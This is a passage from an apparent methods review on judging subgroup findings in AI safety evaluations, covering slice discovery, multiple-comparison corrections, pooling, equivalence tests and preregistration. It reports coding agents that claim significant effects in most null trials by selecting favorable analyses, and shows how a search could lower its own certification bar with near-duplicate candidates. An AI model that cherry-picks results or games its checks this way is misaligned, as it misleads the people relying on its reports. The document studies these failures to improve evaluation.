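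A real replication therefore starts from a written definition of the category, such as "requests for help in tricking someone out of money", not from the prompts that produced the finding. Several people or unrelated models should write the new prompts without seeing the old ones or the results. Paraphrases and translations of the old prompts can show whether wording matters, but they provide little evidence about other requests in the category. Someone should remove near-copies and prompts that do not fit the definition before any model answers them, because removing them afterward would be another chance to select prompts based on the results.

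The claim also determines which prompts the evaluator needs. If the claim is that a new version of a model improved, both versions answer the same new prompts, so it matters less if those prompts are harder than the originals. If the claim is that a model fails more often on fraud than on other topics, the people who write the new fraud prompts also have to write prompts on other topics. Otherwise, a high unsafe rate on fraud might only mean that they write harder prompts.

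Testing on new prompts does not check the scorer, so a false gain caused by a judge model's bias will show up again. A random sample of the new responses should therefore go to human reviewers who do not know which version wrote them.

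## What changes when software does the searching?

Software can compare thousands of slices, while a person can compare only a few dozen by hand. Software can also choose which slices to compare and when to stop. Automated searching makes chance findings more likely, but it is also easier to record and even to repeat.

### How software finds slices

The oldest approach searches combinations of features. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, presented Slice Finder, which looks for groups on which a model makes much larger errors than on the rest of the data. It starts with groups defined by one feature, such as married people in a census, and reports those that stand out. It then narrows the remaining groups by adding a second feature, and so on.

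A Bonferroni correction requires knowing the number of tests in advance, which isn't possible in an open-ended search. Chung and colleagues therefore used alpha-investing, a method that Foster and Stine published in 2008. It treats the tolerated error as a budget. A test at level a reduces the budget by a/(1 − a) if it finds nothing, and every finding adds to the budget. If the budget starts at 0.05 and a finding adds 0.05, a test at the 1% level leaves about 0.04 if it finds nothing and 0.10 if it finds something.

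Slice Finder risks its whole budget on each test. Under Foster and Stine's rules, the first failure leaves nothing for later tests, so the order of the tests matters greatly. Slice Finder starts with the simplest and largest slices, on the assumption that real problems will appear early.

The correction leaves out an earlier step. Slice Finder tests a slice only if its errors exceed those on the remaining data by a minimum amount, such as 0.4 standard deviations, and it measures this difference on the same data it uses for the test. In a slice of 50 examples, 0.4 standard deviations is about 2.8 standard errors, so any slice that meets the minimum has a p-value of about 0.002 or less and is almost certain to pass the test. If the search examines 1,000 such slices and none has a real problem, about two will meet the minimum by chance and both will count as findings. The correction covers only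 those two tests, although the search made 1,000 comparisons.

Features such as age or marital status suit tables of data, but prompts have no such columns. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, used a language model to create them:

1. The language model describes the capability that each benchmark item requires.
2. Another program converts the descriptions into numerical vectors, and a clustering algorithm divides the items into groups, then into smaller groups, until each item stands alone.
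3. The language model writes a description for every group, which produces a tree of capabilities.
4. Starting at the top, a binomial test checks whether the evaluated model's accuracy in each group is significantly below a chosen threshold.
5. EvalTree reports a group as a weakness if it passes this test and all of its sufficiently large subgroups pass too. Otherwise, it looks further down the tree.

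On a mathematics benchmark, for example, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of items on combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of items on geometric relationships that require trigonometry.

EvalTree builds its groups from the items' content without using the model's scores, so the list of candidates does not depend on the results, as León and Anderson's correction for subgroups requires. Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of groups tested, but leave any adjustment to the choice of threshold. They do check the weaknesses on separate items and on other benchmarks. Accuracy on new items in weak groups was generally below the threshold. That check pools all the weak groups, so it supports the list as a whole but can't show which entries are due to chance.

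A subgroup weakness can also reflect how models were judged, even when it isn't due to chance. On Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard, EvalTree found a group of requests about sensitive communication in which GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models. Many of the requests were toxic, and GPT-4 ranked low because voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

Other methods start from the failures. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, grouped similar errors in detecting toxic comments and asked an annotator to confirm a few of them. This needed only 2% to 10% of the available labels on several slices, but people had already defined those slices. *GH-ESD* (2025) presents a method for generating hypotheses about where an image model fails, and warns that the list may be incomplete. *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that researchers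 often choose the number of slices by rule of thumb. When the failures define the slices, the list of candidate slices depends on the results, whereas EvalTree's list does not.

### Do automatically found slices hold up?

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) compared the groups a search finds with those that pass a check. They ran SliceLine, a 2021 slice-search algorithm, on Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to two public benchmarks. On LongBench v2, where the model got 51% of the sampled questions wrong, SliceLine found groups with error rates of 85% to 93%. On MuSiQue, where the overall error rate was 44%, it found groups with error rates of 55% to 57%.

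Repantis and colleagues then applied their own procedure, JANUS, to a list of properties fixed in advance, such as the length of the question. JANUS shuffles each property's yes-or-no labels across the questions to create decoys, which show how large a difference chance can produce. A property that stands out from the decoys must then show a difference of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on held-out questions. None of the 7 properties for MuSiQue or the 41 for LongBench v2 passed the first stage. None passed standard permutation tests either, with or without a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, one property's difference fell from 36 points at first to 5 on the held-out questions.

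SliceLine's groups may still be real. Repantis and colleagues list only single properties for the public benchmarks, but SliceLine's worst group combined three, so they never tested that group itself. The samples were also small, at 150 and 115 questions. In simulations, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points at most 10% of the time, and the difference had to be about 36 to 47 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time. The decoys had no clear advantage. In simulations with no real patterns in the LongBench v2 data, JANUS reported at least one pattern 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini-Hochberg with the same held-out check.

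### Agents that choose the analysis

A language-model agent can search more freely than these algorithms because it can write its own code, read the results and change its approach. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested whether such agents select favorable analyses. They simulated trials of an employment program that had no effect on any outcome, with 2,000 participants in each trial, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect in 54% of the trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

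The data contained nine outcomes, each measured at two dates. Testing all 18 once would produce at least one significant result about 60% of the time if the tests were independent. Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests, so GPT-6-Luna must also have searched among subgroups or ways of analyzing the data. Some agents corrected for multiple testing, but they chose the families of tests to correct after seeing the data. This is the problem Gelman and Loken described, but an evaluator can reset an agent and run it again on other data, which is impossible with a human analyst.

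Gunsilius and colleagues used this to build a correction. They draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's original analysis on each. Then they give the agent a number of subsamples on which that analysis has a p-value at least as low as the original one, and a number on which it is higher. If the agent chooses the same analysis in a share a of the favorable subsamples and a share b of the others, the corrected p-value is

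p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

In one test, GPT-6-Luna was asked for the most compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare. The agent tried six outcomes and reported the one with the clearest negative estimate, which had a p-value of 0.0123. On subsamples, it chose that analysis in 79 of 500 cases where the result looked good and in 32 of 500 cases overall, so it was about 2.5 times as likely to choose the analysis when the result looked good. Multiplying the original p-value by that ratio gives a corrected p-value of 0.03, so the finding remained significant.

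In the simulated trials with no effect, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5%, but it needed 640 extra runs for each analysis. When the program did raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect 49% of the time, compared with 79% for a test fixed in advance.

The agents' behavior depends on the model and the task. Given data from a well-known study of minimum wages, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not lead with its most significant result. It wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence." But the same model reported a significant effect in 74% of the simulated trials.

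Opinions in the prompt seem to affect results less than they did. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that agents told to favor or oppose immigration tended to report results that matched the position they were given. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the pattern disappeared with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), an anti-immigration prompt changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates. Asking for confirmation can still make agents less accurate. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that such prompts made agents less likely to say that a study's data or code were unavailable. Claude Code's accuracy on these cases fell from 100% to 70%, and Codex's from 90% to 60%.

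### A search that records every trial

The best-recorded automated searches come from trading. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, an August 2026 study, a language model could build strategies only by calling a fixed set of tools, so every strategy entered the trial ledger automatically.

The winning strategy, whose Sharpe ratio later fell from 1.69 to 0.18, was the best of 102 recorded trials. The study calculated from the number and spread of the trials that the best of 102 worthless strategies would reach about 1.21. The deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, below the required 0.95, so the study did not certify the strategy. A Bonferroni correction for the same 102 trials would have accepted it, because a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 over five years is about 3.8 standard errors above zero, which gives a corrected one-sided p-value of about 0.008. A complete ledger therefore establishes the number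 of trials, but not which correction to use. The later data do not establish which correction to use either, because the 95% interval for the later Sharpe ratio, −0.80 to 1.14, rules out the original figure but is compatible with a moderate real edge.

Five shorter searches in the study found the same kind of strategy. All five strategies made money in the later period, but none passed the test.

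### Moving the correction inside the search

In that study, the search was over before the correction began. In a follow-up from November 2026, Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, made the correction part of the search. After each trial, a program recalculates the bar that a strategy has to clear:

bar = √V × K(N)

The bar is SR₀ from the deflated Sharpe ratio, calculated from the number of trials so far (N) and the variance of their Sharpe ratios (V). A new strategy becomes the leading candidate only if it beats the previous best and clears the current bar. When the search ends, the program checks the leading candidate against the final bar, which covers all the trials. If the candidate fails, the program returns "no certifiable discovery".

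Gençay ran 53 searches, each with a budget of 100 candidates, using two language models and data on US shares and exchange-traded funds. Of the 37 searches with the bar, 36 reported no certifiable discovery. All 16 searches without it reported a strategy. In later data, the 95% interval for every selected strategy's Sharpe ratio included zero, even for the one that passed the bar. The bar changed what the searches reported, but there is no sign that it helped them find better strategies.

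This bar is more lenient than the August test, and the August winner would have cleared it. The best of 100 independent worthless candidates would clear it about 43% of the time, since it only has to beat an average. But by one measure, about 100 trials amounted to only 6 to 8 independent ones. The best of seven independent worthless candidates would clear a bar set for 100 only about 4% of the time, which may explain why so few searches certified anything.

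The intervals typically extended about 0.9 on either side of the estimate, so they rule out only large edges. Gençay also didn't plant a genuinely good strategy in the data, so the experiment can't show how often the bar would reject one.

The program also used the bar to end three of the 37 searches early, stopping once the bar had been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. These searches ran for 8 or 9 trials, about a twelfth of the usual number, and also certified nothing.

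### How a mediocre candidate lowers the bar

Once the bar is part of the search, the search can influence it. Gençay proved that, under a standard approximation for K, adding a candidate with an exactly average score lowers the bar whenever there are already at least three trials. The new score adds nothing to the sum of squared deviations, but the variance divides that sum by a larger number, so the spread, √V, shrinks by a fraction of about 1/(2N). K(N) grows by a fraction of only about 1/(2N ln N), too little to offset this.

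Suppose a search has recorded 40 strategies whose Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5. K(40) is 2.19, so the bar is 1.095. One more average strategy shrinks the spread by 1.3% and raises K by 0.4%, which lowers the bar to 1.086. The effect of a single candidate is tiny, but it accumulates:

| Trials recorded | Standard deviation of scores | K(N) | Plain bar | Bar with a minimum variance of 0.12 | Bar that never falls |
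|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.50 | 2.19 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 70 | 0.38 | 2.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 2.53 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 2.77 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 1.09 |

A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 fails after 40 trials and passes after 70, although nobody has learned anything new about it. In this example, padding the search with any score within about 0.8 standard deviations of the average lowers the bar, and more than half of ordinary candidates fall in that range. A search could therefore lower the bar without anyone intending to cheat.

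The last two columns show Gençay's two defenses. A minimum variance, fixed in advance from earlier searches, limits how far the bar can fall. It has no effect until the variance falls to that minimum, which in this example takes more than 40 average candidates. After that, the bar rises again because only K(N) still changes.

A bar that never falls removes the benefit of padding entirely, but it can be too strict. If the 41st strategy scores 2.0 below the average, the bar rises permanently from 1.09 to 1.28, even though one terrible strategy is little evidence about whether the best one is real. Once a search has a leading candidate, this rule also favors adding minor variations over trying something new, because unusual candidates can raise the bar.

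Gençay tested both defenses by inserting 30 near-average duplicates into 12 recorded series of trials. The plain bar typically fell by 0.18, and the bar with a minimum variance fell by 0.05. Evidence that language models exploit this weakness themselves is weak. When the model could see a plain bar, 69% of its candidates were near-duplicates, compared with 65% when it could not, but each figure is the median of only three searches.

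Replacing N with the effective number of trials would make the problem worse, because near-duplicates reduce both that number and the spread, and the bar depends on both. Gençay therefore uses the full count during the search and calculates the effective number only afterward.

### What carries over to safety testing

No published study appears to have used this design on slices of safety benchmarks. *What survives honest evaluation?* suggests the design for other automated searches but notes that it is untested outside trading.

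The ledger should be easy to keep here too. If one program computes every slice's result, recording them all takes almost no extra work and gives the evaluator the complete results that resampling and CSCV require. The restriction to fixed tools matters, though, because an agent that can read the raw responses may notice that several failures involve medical questions and then run a single test on those. The ledger would then list one trial and omit the search that led to it.

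Rerunning the agent could in principle reveal that kind of selection, but safety benchmarks are often too small. Gunsilius and colleagues gave the agent a tenth of the simulated data each time. In a benchmark with 50 prompts per category, a tenth is five prompts per category, and an agent might well behave differently with so few. Another option, which *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests for research that relies on language models, is to fix the analysis now and run it with the next model. An evaluator could do this with a judge model, since nobody can have tried out scoring instructions on a judge that does not exist yet.

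Safety evaluators can also avoid the weakness in Gençay's bar, which is that it depends on the spread between slices. They can instead calculate the standard error of a slice's gain from its unsafe rates and number of prompts. In the 40-category example, the bar would be 6 points times K(N), so it would rise with every added slice of the same size.

"Nothing found" could become a normal result of an automated safety search, as it was in 36 of Gençay's 37 searches. But it would be easy to misread, because most real changes in small categories go undetected. The search's report should also state how large a change the search could have detected.

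The aim of the search also matters. A trading firm that misses a good strategy loses an opportunity, but when a tester misses a vulnerability, someone else can still find it. A rule that stops the search after eight unpromising trials saves money in trading, but it could end a search for dangerous behavior far too early. Before relying on such a rule, an evaluator would need to plant known vulnerabilities in a model and count how many the search reports.

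## When is correcting for many comparisons the wrong response to a safety result?

Every correction for many comparisons reduces false discoveries by making real effects harder to detect, so it is worthwhile only when a false discovery is worse than a missed effect. A trader who acts on a false discovery loses money, but a safety evaluator who dismisses a real hazard as noise may leave people exposed to it, which is often worse than spending a week on a false alarm.

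Harvey and Liu recommend strict family-wise control for a space mission, but the right level of strictness depends on what the engineers are testing for. Strict control keeps faulty parts off the rocket if they test whether each part works, but lets more faulty parts through if they assume each part is sound and test whether it is faulty. In AI safety, claiming a safety gain is like claiming that a part works, and claiming a hazard is like claiming that a part is faulty. An evaluator should therefore demand strong evidence before announcing that a new version is safer on some topic, but much less evidence before investigating a topic on which it looks dangerous.

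Fairness auditors already make this distinction. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use strict family-wise control to certify that an algorithm performs adequately for a group. They control only the false discovery rate when flagging groups it may treat badly, because wrongly flagging a group does less damage than wrongly certifying the algorithm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, apply similar reasoning to experiments on whether AI makes people better at causing harm. They recommend samples large enough to detect the smallest worrying effect 95% of the time. They also warn that corrections such as Bonferroni "can hide real risks", and want researchers to publish both raw and corrected p-values. *AILuminate* applies the same priority to scoring, using evaluator models designed to minimize the share of unsafe responses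 they wrongly pass.

False alarms can also delay a useful model, lead a developer to make it refuse harmless requests, or damage a company's reputation. A loose threshold is therefore easier to defend for deciding what to investigate than for deciding what to publish.

### Existence claims and rate claims

A claim that a model can fail in some way needs no correction for many comparisons, because a single reproducible example establishes it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as a type of "existence proof". Someone still has to check the example, because a judge model that screens millions of responses will wrongly flag some.

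"This group of prompts is worse than others" is a rate claim, so it does need a correction. One harmful response can support an existence claim against a model and a rate claim in its favor. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts and asks whether a model's true rate of harmful responses is 1% or 0.5%. The model would give about five harmful responses on average at 1%, and two or three at 0.5%. A single harmful response proves that the model can fail, but it also favors the lower rate by a factor of about seven.

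Existence proofs are misleading when researchers treat them as rates. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported an 89% success rate for one jailbreak and 31% for another. The first method had generated 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the most promising, while the second had generated only one. A request that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 requests from another study and sent each one 50 times to the model Llama 2 7B, without any jailbreak but with the randomness of its responses increased. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. That study had reported 31% with one attempt per request, though it used a different judge.

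A claim about a rate also has to specify a population. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. A claim that a model handles fraud badly is normally about the larger population. The estimate can then be off because of which 50 fraud prompts someone happened to write, even if the evaluator measured the model's behavior on those 50 perfectly.

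### How many hazards does a correction miss?

Suppose a model's unsafe rate is 2% in 39 slices and 10% in one, with 50 prompts in each, and the evaluator knows the 2% baseline exactly. In an uncorrected one-sided test at the 5% level, a slice is significant if it has at least four unsafe responses. The bad slice reaches that number about 75% of the time. After a Bonferroni correction for 40 slices, it needs six, which it reaches only about 38% of the time. The correction reduces the chance of at least one false alarm from about 50% to 2%, but it also halves the chance of finding the bad slice.

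Kaur's rule for release decisions weighs the probability of each mistake by the harm it does, and the same reasoning works for slices. An evaluator should flag a slice if the odds that it is bad, multiplied by the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm, exceed 1. Before the test, the odds that any one slice is bad are 1 to 39. Four unsafe responses out of 50 are about 12 times as likely at an unsafe rate of 10% as at 2%, so they raise the odds to about 1 to 3. The evaluator should then flag the slice if a miss does more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm.

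| Unsafe responses needed | Chance of flagging the bad slice | Average number of false alarms | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm, for which this threshold is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 10.3 | 93 to 506 |
| 3 | 89% | 3.1 | 17 to 93 |
| 4 (uncorrected) | 75% | 0.7 | 3 to 17 |
| 5 | 57% | 0.1 | 0.6 to 3 |
| 6 (Bonferroni) | 38% | 0.02 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

The Bonferroni threshold is the best choice only for someone who considers a false alarm at least 1.7 times as harmful as a missed hazard. This ratio assumes that one slice in 40 is bad. If bad slices are rarer, a miss has to be more harmful relative to a false alarm to justify the same threshold.

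### Screening loosely, then confirming

An evaluator can use a loose threshold without accepting all its false alarms by retesting the flagged slices on new prompts. In the same example, the evaluator could flag every slice with three or more unsafe responses, write 200 new prompts for each, and confirm those with at least ten unsafe responses out of 200. On average, this flags about four slices and so takes about 800 new prompts. It finds the bad slice about 89% of the time, and the chance of confirming a false alarm is about 2%, the same as with Bonferroni. Spreading those 800 prompts evenly over all 40 slices and applying the Bonferroni correction would raise the detection rate only from 38% to 56%.

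The second stage cannot recover slices that the screen missed. A slice with a true rate of 4%, twice the baseline, would pass the screen only about a third of the time. The approach also depends on someone running the second stage, with prompts independent enough to count as a replication. Otherwise, people may treat the flagged slices as confirmed findings.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling changes the estimates themselves by pulling each slice's result toward the overall average. Noisy slices move the most. In its simplest form,

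pooled estimate = (μ/τ² + y/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²)

where y is the slice's measured rate, s is its standard error, μ is the average rate across slices, and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across slices.

Suppose the average unsafe rate is 10%, true rates vary across slices with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a slice of 50 prompts shows a rate of 20%. The standard error of the slice's rate is about 4.2 points, so its variance s² is 18, while the variance of the true rates τ² is 9. The pooled estimate is (10/9 + 20/18) / (1/9 + 1/18), or 13.3%, which removes two thirds of the slice's apparent excess over the average. With 500 prompts and the same observed rate, s² would be 1.8 and the estimate would be 18.3%.

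Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that pooling usually makes a separate correction unnecessary. In most fields, they say, true differences are rarely exactly zero, so the errors that matter are getting a difference's direction wrong or badly misjudging its size. A Bonferroni correction only widens the interval around an exaggerated estimate, whereas pooling shifts the estimates toward each other. They simulated a study of exam coaching in eight schools with similar true effects and compared every pair of schools. Conventional uncorrected tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right direction. With pooling, the figures were 5% and 89%. When true differences are large, pooling barely moves the estimates. In a comparison of mathematics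 scores across US states, pooling found more differences than a false discovery rate correction did.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) brought this approach to AI evaluations at the UK AI Security Institute with *HiBayES*, which estimates a model's performance in all domains together. They say this removes the need to adjust for multiple comparisons.

For safety, the main risk is that pooling hides a rare but real failure. Suppose slices average 2%, true rates typically vary by 1 point, and one slice has five unsafe responses out of 50. The pooled estimate for that slice is 3.6%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 6%. If the slice's true rate is 10%, the estimate is little more than a third of the true rate, and the interval excludes it. The method assumes that the slices are exchangeable, meaning nobody had a reason beforehand to expect one to be worse than another. Gelman and colleagues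 say that any such reason should be included in the model. That helps with topics already known to be difficult, but not with an unanticipated gap in a safeguard.

The prior for the variation between slices therefore matters a great deal. In one HiBayES example, it has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. That caused no problem there because the benchmarks had thousands of questions, which kept the estimates for coding and reasoning far apart, at 47% and 84%. But if harm categories had a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds and an average unsafe rate of 2%, a category with five unsafe responses out of 50 would get an estimate of only 2.1%.

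Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, object that HiBayES uses non-informative priors and ignores how often users make each kind of request. A prior with a scale of 0.1 is hardly non-informative, but their alternative is useful because it reports a range of results across plausible priors. For the slice with five unsafe responses out of 50, letting the typical variation range from 1 to 4 points gives estimates from 3.6% to 8.5%, which shows readers that the answer depends heavily on the assumed variation.

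### Bounds for every group at once

Simultaneous bounds keep each group's estimate but widen its margin of error to account for the whole search. Cherian and Candès set these margins by resampling the largest error across all groups, much like the resampled threshold for the largest gain, with an adjustment for group size. In large samples, all the bounds hold at once with a stated probability, such as 95%. An auditor can therefore look at the results before choosing which groups to discuss, as long as those groups belong to the collection the bounds cover.

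Cherian and Candès tried their methods on COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. They looked for groups defined by race, sex and age in which COMPAS wrongly rated people as high-risk at least 5 percentage points more often than average. They flagged groups using the looser false discovery rate, set at 10%. With data on 6,781 defendants, they flagged nearly every group under 25, a more specific finding than the racial disparity found in earlier work.

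Certification also works poorly for small groups. In one simulation with 1,600 observations, a method for certifying groups approved only about 6% of those that met the standard. Harm categories with 50 prompts would fare no better. If a category has no unsafe responses in 50 prompts, a Bonferroni correction for all 40 categories raises the 95% upper bound on its unsafe rate from about 6% to 12.5%. To certify a rate below 2% in every category, the evaluator would need about 330 prompts in each, with no unsafe responses. This strictness is appropriate because a certificate is a claim of safety.

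### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

A test that is too small can easily miss a real problem. In the example with one bad slice, the corrected test misses a fivefold increase in the unsafe rate 62% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that red teaming often misses flaws when testers have limited access or resources.

Kaur shows that the value of a clean result depends on how rare the harm is. A model that responds harmfully to 1% of prompts would get through 299 independent prompts without a harmful response only 5% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. A model with a rate of 0.1% would get through 520 prompts 59% of the time. The value of a clean result also depends on the testers' skill. If a red team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, failing to break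 a model raises the odds that it is acceptable ninefold. If the team would break both kinds 90% of the time, its failure is not evidence either way.

To show that two versions are about equally safe, an evaluator needs an equivalence test:

1. Before seeing the results, choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, such as 2 points.
2. Test whether the new version is less than 2 points worse than the old one.
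3. Test whether it is less than 2 points better.
4. Call the versions equivalent only if both tests are significant. At the 5% level, this means that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2.

A study with too few prompts produces a wide interval, so it fails this test instead of passing by default. A statistically significant difference can still fall within the margin, as happened with one scaffold when Gringras used a margin of 2 points.

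Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model (one altered to run on less hardware) was equivalent to the original. None stated a margin in advance. Singh also gives a formula for the number of prompts needed:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)²

Here m is the margin and d is the share of prompts on which the two versions get different labels. If both versions have an unsafe rate of 10% and fail independently, d is 18%, and a 2-point margin requires about 2,780 prompts. Singh says this gives an 80% chance of passing if the versions are truly equal, but the chance is only 60% because both tests have to succeed. Reaching 80% means replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which requires about 3,850 prompts. The 2,780 figure is correct for testing only whether the new version is less than 2 points worse, because that needs just one test, and this question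 often matters more in safety.

A category with 50 prompts would need a margin of about 18 points to have the same 80% chance of passing. With that margin, a version could pass even if its unsafe rate had nearly tripled from 10%.

Some procedures resemble equivalence tests but are weaker. For example, an evaluator can report the smallest margin that the data would satisfy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this, but treats such margins only as limits on how large an effect could be. In one replication, the estimated difference was 0.08 standard deviations, but the data could rule out only differences of 0.43 or more, so the result was inconclusive.

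Luettgau and colleagues propose calling two models equivalent if one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule has no preset margin, and a small sample can make it easier to meet by widening one of the intervals. Suppose one model gives 200 unsafe responses to 2,000 prompts, and another gives 3 unsafe responses to 30 prompts. With a flat prior, the intervals are about 9% to 11% and 3% to 24%. The first lies inside the second, so the models count as equivalent, although the second model's rate of unsafe responses could be more than twice the first's.

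Even a proper equivalence test compares only overall rates. Singh found 145 comparisons in which the original and compressed models had identical accuracy, and in 128 of them the models got different questions right. A new model version could similarly keep the same unsafe rate while replacing old failures with more dangerous ones.

### Biased scorers and mislabeled effects

None of these methods can detect a scorer that is consistently wrong. The AI Security Institute notes that judge models may favor longer responses or those from their own model family. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attackers break each of two systems 50% of the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both but makes different kinds of errors on each, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. With 500 prompts per system, that gap would remain significant after a correction for thousands of comparisons,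 and pooling would treat it as real.

A bad scorer can also make an equivalence test pass. If it misses three quarters of unsafe responses from both versions, a real 4-point deterioration will look like 1 point, which is within a 2-point margin. Even a mechanical scoring step can change a score by more than the effect under study. When Singh changed only the filter that extracts answers from one model's responses, the model's measured accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 23% to 57%.

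The label on an effect can be wrong even if the scores are right, as in the SycEval audit. Chouldechova and colleagues found another case in a study of jailbreaks. In that study, requests about political activities had the highest success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts in that category and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

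## What should an evaluator record and report?

Most of the checks described so far depend on facts that only the evaluator has, such as how many slices they compared, which scorers they tried and when they settled on a category. Readers can judge a subgroup finding only if the evaluator records and publishes these facts.

### What benchmarks report now

Many benchmark papers do not report how noisy even their main scores are. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 8% of these benchmarks concerned alignment, so the figure mostly describes tests of ability.

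*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 papers on safety benchmarks. Of these, 94% acknowledged uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer. The papers typically gave a single figure without a confidence interval. AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, also reports a refusal rate of 89% without an interval, although its developers did check their judge model against human labels. Only 34% of the 210 papers specified which risks they did not cover.

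A confidence interval for the overall score is not enough to judge a slice, because a slice's standard error is much larger. The usual formulas for these intervals also treat prompts as a random sample from a larger population, but Bean and colleagues found that only 17% of benchmarks chose any of their items at random from a defined set of tasks. Published intervals therefore often leave out part of the uncertainty.

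### What official guidance asks for

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for each test item as well as totals, and qualify their claims. It also lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.

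Results for each prompt would help most with subgroup findings. If a file gives every prompt's category and both versions' labels, a reader can calculate the gain in every category and run the resampling test. But the reader could not tell from the file whether the evaluator tried other scorers or system prompts and left them out.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) comes closer to requiring a trial ledger. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Under its guidance, evaluators who repeatedly refine a prompt or scoring rubric should document what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. However, the guidance does not cover interpreting results or testing safeguards, and many subgroup claims about safety involve both. It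 also still refers readers to the draft version of AI 800-2.

According to the same document, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Reproducibility alone does not rule out a chance finding. If an evaluator picks the best of 40 categories and publishes the responses and code, anyone who reruns the analysis will find the same gain.

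### Fixing the plan in advance

Preregistration is a dated public record of hypotheses and analyses that researchers make before they collect data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposed a template for experiments that treat language models like human participants, for example in economic games. The researcher records:

- the exact model version, the date of access, and settings such as the randomness of responses
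- every prompt word for word, including the instructions for any judge model
- the pilot history, meaning how many prompts and models the researcher tried first and whether those results shaped the hypotheses
- which analyses are confirmatory and which are exploratory
- the outcome, statistical test and decision rule for each confirmatory analysis
- how the analysis will treat refusals and unreadable responses
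- every variant in a planned robustness check, with a commitment to report them all

To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates toward it. The experiment had 2,430 versions, one for each combination of nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Some versions showed stronger anchoring than people usually do, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that happened to show anchoring and present their agreement as evidence that the result was robust.

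Evaluators can do this kind of searching across a benchmark's slices even when its test set and metrics are fixed. Vaccaro sees less room for it in ordinary benchmarks because those are fixed, which may be true of the headline score. An evaluator who adapts the template should also list the slices, the scorer, the family of tests, the correction, and the smallest change worth detecting.

A plan can include decisions that depend on the data, as long as it states the rule for making them. For example, an evaluator could commit to the two-stage screen described earlier and fix its thresholds beforehand. The results would determine which categories to retest, but they could not influence the rule for choosing them.

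### Judging a subgroup claim

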